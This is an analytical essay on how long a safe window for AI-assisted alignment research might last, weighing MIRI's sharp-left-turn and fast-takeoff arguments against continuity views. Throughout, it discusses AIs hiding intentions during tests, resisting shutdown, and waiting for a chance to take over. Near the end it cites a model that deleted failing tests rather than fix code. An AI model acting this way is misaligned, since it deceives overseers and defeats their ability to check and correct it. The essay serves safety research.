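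Safety tests might not show how an AI would act if it could take over, because the AI might be able to tell whether it has a real opportunity. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power. Engineers can learn from crash tests because a car behaves the same way in a laboratory as on the road, but an AI waiting for its chance would behave differently in a test.

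Shlegeris accepts that the step is frightening if the AIs are already working against their developers, and he aims to reach it with AIs that are not. Much therefore depends on whether developers can align the first AIs capable of serious research, with help from weaker ones.

### Crossing the gap too fast

MIRI's argument from speed starts with the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days, without studying any human games. *The Problem* generalises from cases like this:

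1. AI progress does not stop at human level.
2. Once AI can do a task at all, it very soon does it far better than any person.
3. Science and engineering will follow the same pattern.
4. An AI far better than people at science and engineering could defeat humanity.

If all four hold, very little time separates an AI that can do useful alignment research from one that could defeat humanity.

Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, accepts that AI will probably not meet strong technical obstacles near human level. He expects it to take years rather than decades to go from AI with a large impact on the world to an unrecognisable world. He also sees a real chance that this will take only months, so he does not rule out a very short window for alignment research.

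The claim that AI surpasses people as soon as it can do a task is much weaker. Ryan Greenblatt objected that it was false for Go, chess, essay writing and programming, among other tasks. A MIRI researcher agreed that the wording was exaggerated. By the researcher's estimates, chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s but took about 40 years to become seriously superhuman. Go took about eight years from 2009, and recognising dogs in pictures took about five years from 2012. The researcher offered a milder claim, that people can usually no longer compete within a handful of years after AI first matches professionals.

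Shlegeris answered that those few years change the argument because superintelligence would then arrive in a world that already had human-level AIs, which people could use for alignment research and to defend against more dangerous systems. He thinks a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

The dates may overstate the length of the window, because they start when AI could do each task at all. The MIRI researcher pointed out that an image recogniser is useless for a job that tolerates 10% errors until its error rate falls below 10%. By then, it is already much faster and cheaper than a person. If alignment research demands very reliable judgement, AI may likewise become useful for it only late in its progress through the human range.

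AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are poor evidence for how long AI takes to cross the human range. The figure describes one training run by a company that had already built a Go program strong enough to beat a world champion. It shows how fast a good method can cross that range, but leaves out the time the field takes to find such a method.

A single fast run is still a problem for plans that depend on human-level AI researchers. Developers can save copies of a model as it trains, so even a run that passed through the human range in three days could leave them with a human-level copy. But they would have to notice in time and choose to use that copy rather than a stronger one. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) identifies the main difficulty as stopping at an AI that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people.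 The window would then depend more on the developers' restraint than on the speed of training.

Go also suits AI unusually well. The rules are exact, each game ends with a clear result, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Much of AI research offers clear scores too, but its experiments take far more computing power than a game of Go, and the hardest alignment questions have no score. MIRI accepts that slow tests would prevent a civilisation that thinks 10,000 times faster than ours from developing technology 10,000 times faster. It expects such minds to plan carefully and run few tests, as the designers of space probes do. However, an AI that did 200 years of thinking every week would probably be far past the danger threshold, so this argument applies more to what happens after the window closes than to how long the window lasts.

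Greenblatt expects at least half a year to a year in which AIs are very helpful for safety research, even without a pause or technical barrier. He gives roughly a 35% chance that both AIs do not scheme before they surpass human experts at nearly everything and people have enough time to hand alignment research over to them successfully. The window in this scenario is short in calendar time, but by his labour calculation each AI would still do years of work in it.

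A MIRI employee replied that this assumes the hard part is already solved, because it starts with AIs that people can trust with open-ended research. The employee also expected AI to keep helping capabilities research more than safety research, so safety would fall further behind as AI improved. This reply does not depend on a sudden jump. If it is correct, even three years of human-level AI could leave alignment in a worse position than before.

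### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, describes a jump that would make earlier alignment research obsolete. In what he calls a sharp left turn, an AI's abilities extend to fields far outside its training, but its alignment does not extend with them. His argument has four main steps:

1. At some point, an AI will generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, perhaps without special training for its greatest feats.
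2. Many kinds of training push AIs towards the same general skills, because accurate and useful thinking works everywhere.
3. Nothing comparable pushes AIs towards the goals their developers intended.
4. Those general skills give an AI reasons to overcome the restraints it learned in training, such as allowing people to shut it down.

Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains its AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions well, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one of them makes the turn. It still faces unpleasant facts as it was trained to, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because what the company learned during the window applied only to AIs that were not yet dangerous.

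Yudkowsky gives a reason for the difference between skills and goals. False beliefs lead to predictions that turn out wrong, and training then adjusts whatever produced them. But training doesn't correct a goal that fits every training example and diverges from the intended one elsewhere. Both authors conclude that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

The argument shows that high intelligence is compatible with many goals, but not that an AI with a good goal would lose that goal. MIRI itself argues that an AI pursuing a goal will resist attempts to change it, and an AI that already wanted to do what people intended would have the same reason to protect its goal. Soares therefore also has to claim that current training produces only shallow habits that conflict with whatever the AI is really pursuing. That may be true, but it is a claim about particular training methods, which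 alignment researchers could improve during the window.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving descendants, yet people did not come to want descendants above all else, and when they became intelligent enough they invented contraception. He notes that humans with machines far exceed other animals in flying speed, altitude and the weight they can carry, which suggests a sudden rise in ability. He lists some objections, including that natural selection was not an intelligent designer and that culture may explain the human advantage, but does not answer them in detail.

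Christiano considers evolution a weak analogy for AI training, because developers can shape training deliberately, and he prefers to compare training to animal breeding. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, the result would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not fail until far beyond that range. Similarly, during the window, each generation of trusted AIs could help train the next. The comparison is less reassuring if breeders work in a hurry or cannot tell friendly animals from ones that only act friendly.

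Evolution and AI training also differ in what the learner can understand. The researcher Alex Turner points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so rewards could not reinforce it. Language models learn much about human wishes from text, so training at least has a suitable concept to reinforce. This removes one obstacle present in evolution, but an AI can still understand what people want without wanting it.

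Evolution is thus good evidence that training a mind for one goal can produce a general intelligence that pursues another. But it is only one case, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, and it is barely relevant to what a developer who foresaw the problem could do about it.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One reason to believe it is that recognising a good outcome is often easier than achieving one. Byrnes reconciles the two views partly by pointing out that they assume different amounts of human supervision, and ends up mostly pessimistic. People can frequently correct an AI that works slowly under supervision, but AIs would have to work almost unsupervised to do years of research in two months. A short window could therefore create the conditions in which Soares's argument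 is strongest.

### What continuity would guarantee

Google DeepMind instead bases its safety plans on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as computation and research effort rise gradually (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). Developers could then test safety methods on AIs only slightly weaker than the next ones. Christiano similarly argues that foreseeable methods do not require a drastic leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training for alignment as intelligence gradually increases.

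If the assumption holds, it counts against a sharp left turn in capabilities. But continuous progress can still be too fast to give developers enough time, because the assumption relates progress to inputs, not to time. Suppose developers test their methods after every tenfold increase in effective compute. A gap of three orders of magnitude gives them the same number of tests at any speed, but they have 12 months for each round at one order of magnitude a year and about five weeks at ten orders of magnitude a year.

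An AI's behaviour could also change suddenly even if its capabilities improved continuously. An AI that meant to act against humans only when it could win might cooperate until a small improvement made success likely, then stop.

### Sudden gains in 2026

Recent results suggest how fast new abilities can appear. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests whether AIs can explore unfamiliar, game-like environments and work out what to do. In March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

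This supports MIRI's expectation of fast gains. The test is meant to measure how AIs handle new situations, so it is closer to what Soares describes than a test of familiar material would be. If the ability to do open-ended alignment research arrived as quickly, and dangerous abilities came with it, a company would have months to react.

A steep rise in scores can also come from steady improvement. Suppose a game requires ten correct steps in a row. An AI that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes 0.6% of games. At 90% it finishes 35%, and at 96.5% it finishes 70%. Someone who measured accuracy on single steps would have seen the improvement coming, which favours Google DeepMind's view of continuity.

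But the same arithmetic applies to dangerous tasks. If an attack on a company's security also needs ten steps in a row, modest gains in reliability at each step may take an AI from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. Developers who waited for a successful attack in testing would get little warning, although measuring the steps separately could give them more.

A model's score also depends on the setup used to test it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, nearly 30 points more than with the standard one. A developer who relied on the standard result would have underestimated what the model could already do. The danger threshold could therefore be closer than a test suggests, though better tools might also make existing AIs more useful for alignment.

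Evidence from mathematics also supports both sides. In July 2025, AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI went very quickly from the level of talented teenagers to beyond that of the best mathematicians, which fits MIRI's view that human level is not a natural stopping point.

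But AI went far beyond people in mathematics without defeating humanity, so a great intellectual achievement does not by itself show that an AI is dangerous. Its mathematical ability was also uneven. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The company's papers reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%. Models also designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. MIRI's *The Problem* also predicts that weak AIs will have a mix of superhuman and subhuman skills.

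The window depends on the order in which those skills arrive. If AI first becomes superhuman at work that people can check, it can help with the mathematical parts of alignment while still lacking the range of skills needed for a takeover. If it gains dangerous skills such as hacking before good judgement about alignment, the uneven progress makes things worse. Hacking, like mathematics, gives clear feedback, so the recent gains are a reason both to expect useful help and to worry that dangerous skills will come first.

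Neither result directly tests the sharp left turn. Soares predicts that trained restraints fail as abilities spread, but game scores and proofs measure only the abilities. To test his claim, researchers would have to compare how well safety methods worked before and after abilities spread.

### Observations that would favour each side

The best evidence against the claim that AI becomes dangerous no later than it becomes useful would be AIs doing open-ended alignment research well for a long period. Fixing failures that existing metrics already measure would not be enough, because Yudkowsky's argument is about work that people cannot easily check. It would be stronger evidence if AIs proposed new theories of how training shapes motives and correctly predicted the results of experiments nobody had run. Yudkowsky's position would look much more plausible if AIs stayed bad at such work until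 they could also defeat the security of the companies that run them.

The most informative measurement of takeoff speed is the time between the first AI that helps with a difficult kind of research and the first that far surpasses experts at it. Several gaps of a year or more, in fields without automatic scoring, would support Greenblatt and Shlegeris's view. Gaps of a few weeks would support MIRI's, especially if a single training run produced the whole improvement.

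Researchers can test for a sharp left turn by applying the same safety method to increasingly capable models. Yudkowsky argued in the LessWrong debate that methods are already failing, citing an Anthropic model that deleted failing tests instead of fixing its code. Shlegeris replied that people had predicted that kind of cheating for years, so he does not count it as a surprise that came with greater capability. He thinks that if methods against cheating had worked well on models up to the capability level of AI researchers, they would probably keep working for one more order of magnitude of effective compute, provided the researchers using them were careful. He would be more worried if every order of magnitude brought strange new failures that nobody could find in weaker models, even when looking for them.

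Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AIs pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he cannot say exactly which levels. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view, because he expects AIs to give them before the turn. He admits that this makes his view inconvenient to test, and that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late.

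Critics see the difficulty of testing this claim as a serious weakness. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky has not made predictions that would let others compare their records, and offers to make some himself. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu raise the same objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their critique of the book. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces the critique with comments. A claim that is hard to test can still be true, but it does not justify the confidence of MIRI's leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively soon.

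People who think a safe window exists also rely on an assumption nobody can fully test in advance, which is that safety methods will keep working past the danger threshold. If the methods had survived three tenfold increases in effective compute, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule, would give them an 80% chance of surviving a fourth. But the rule treats every increase as alike, and the one that crosses the threshold is the first at which an AI that had been pretending to be aligned could gain by stopping.
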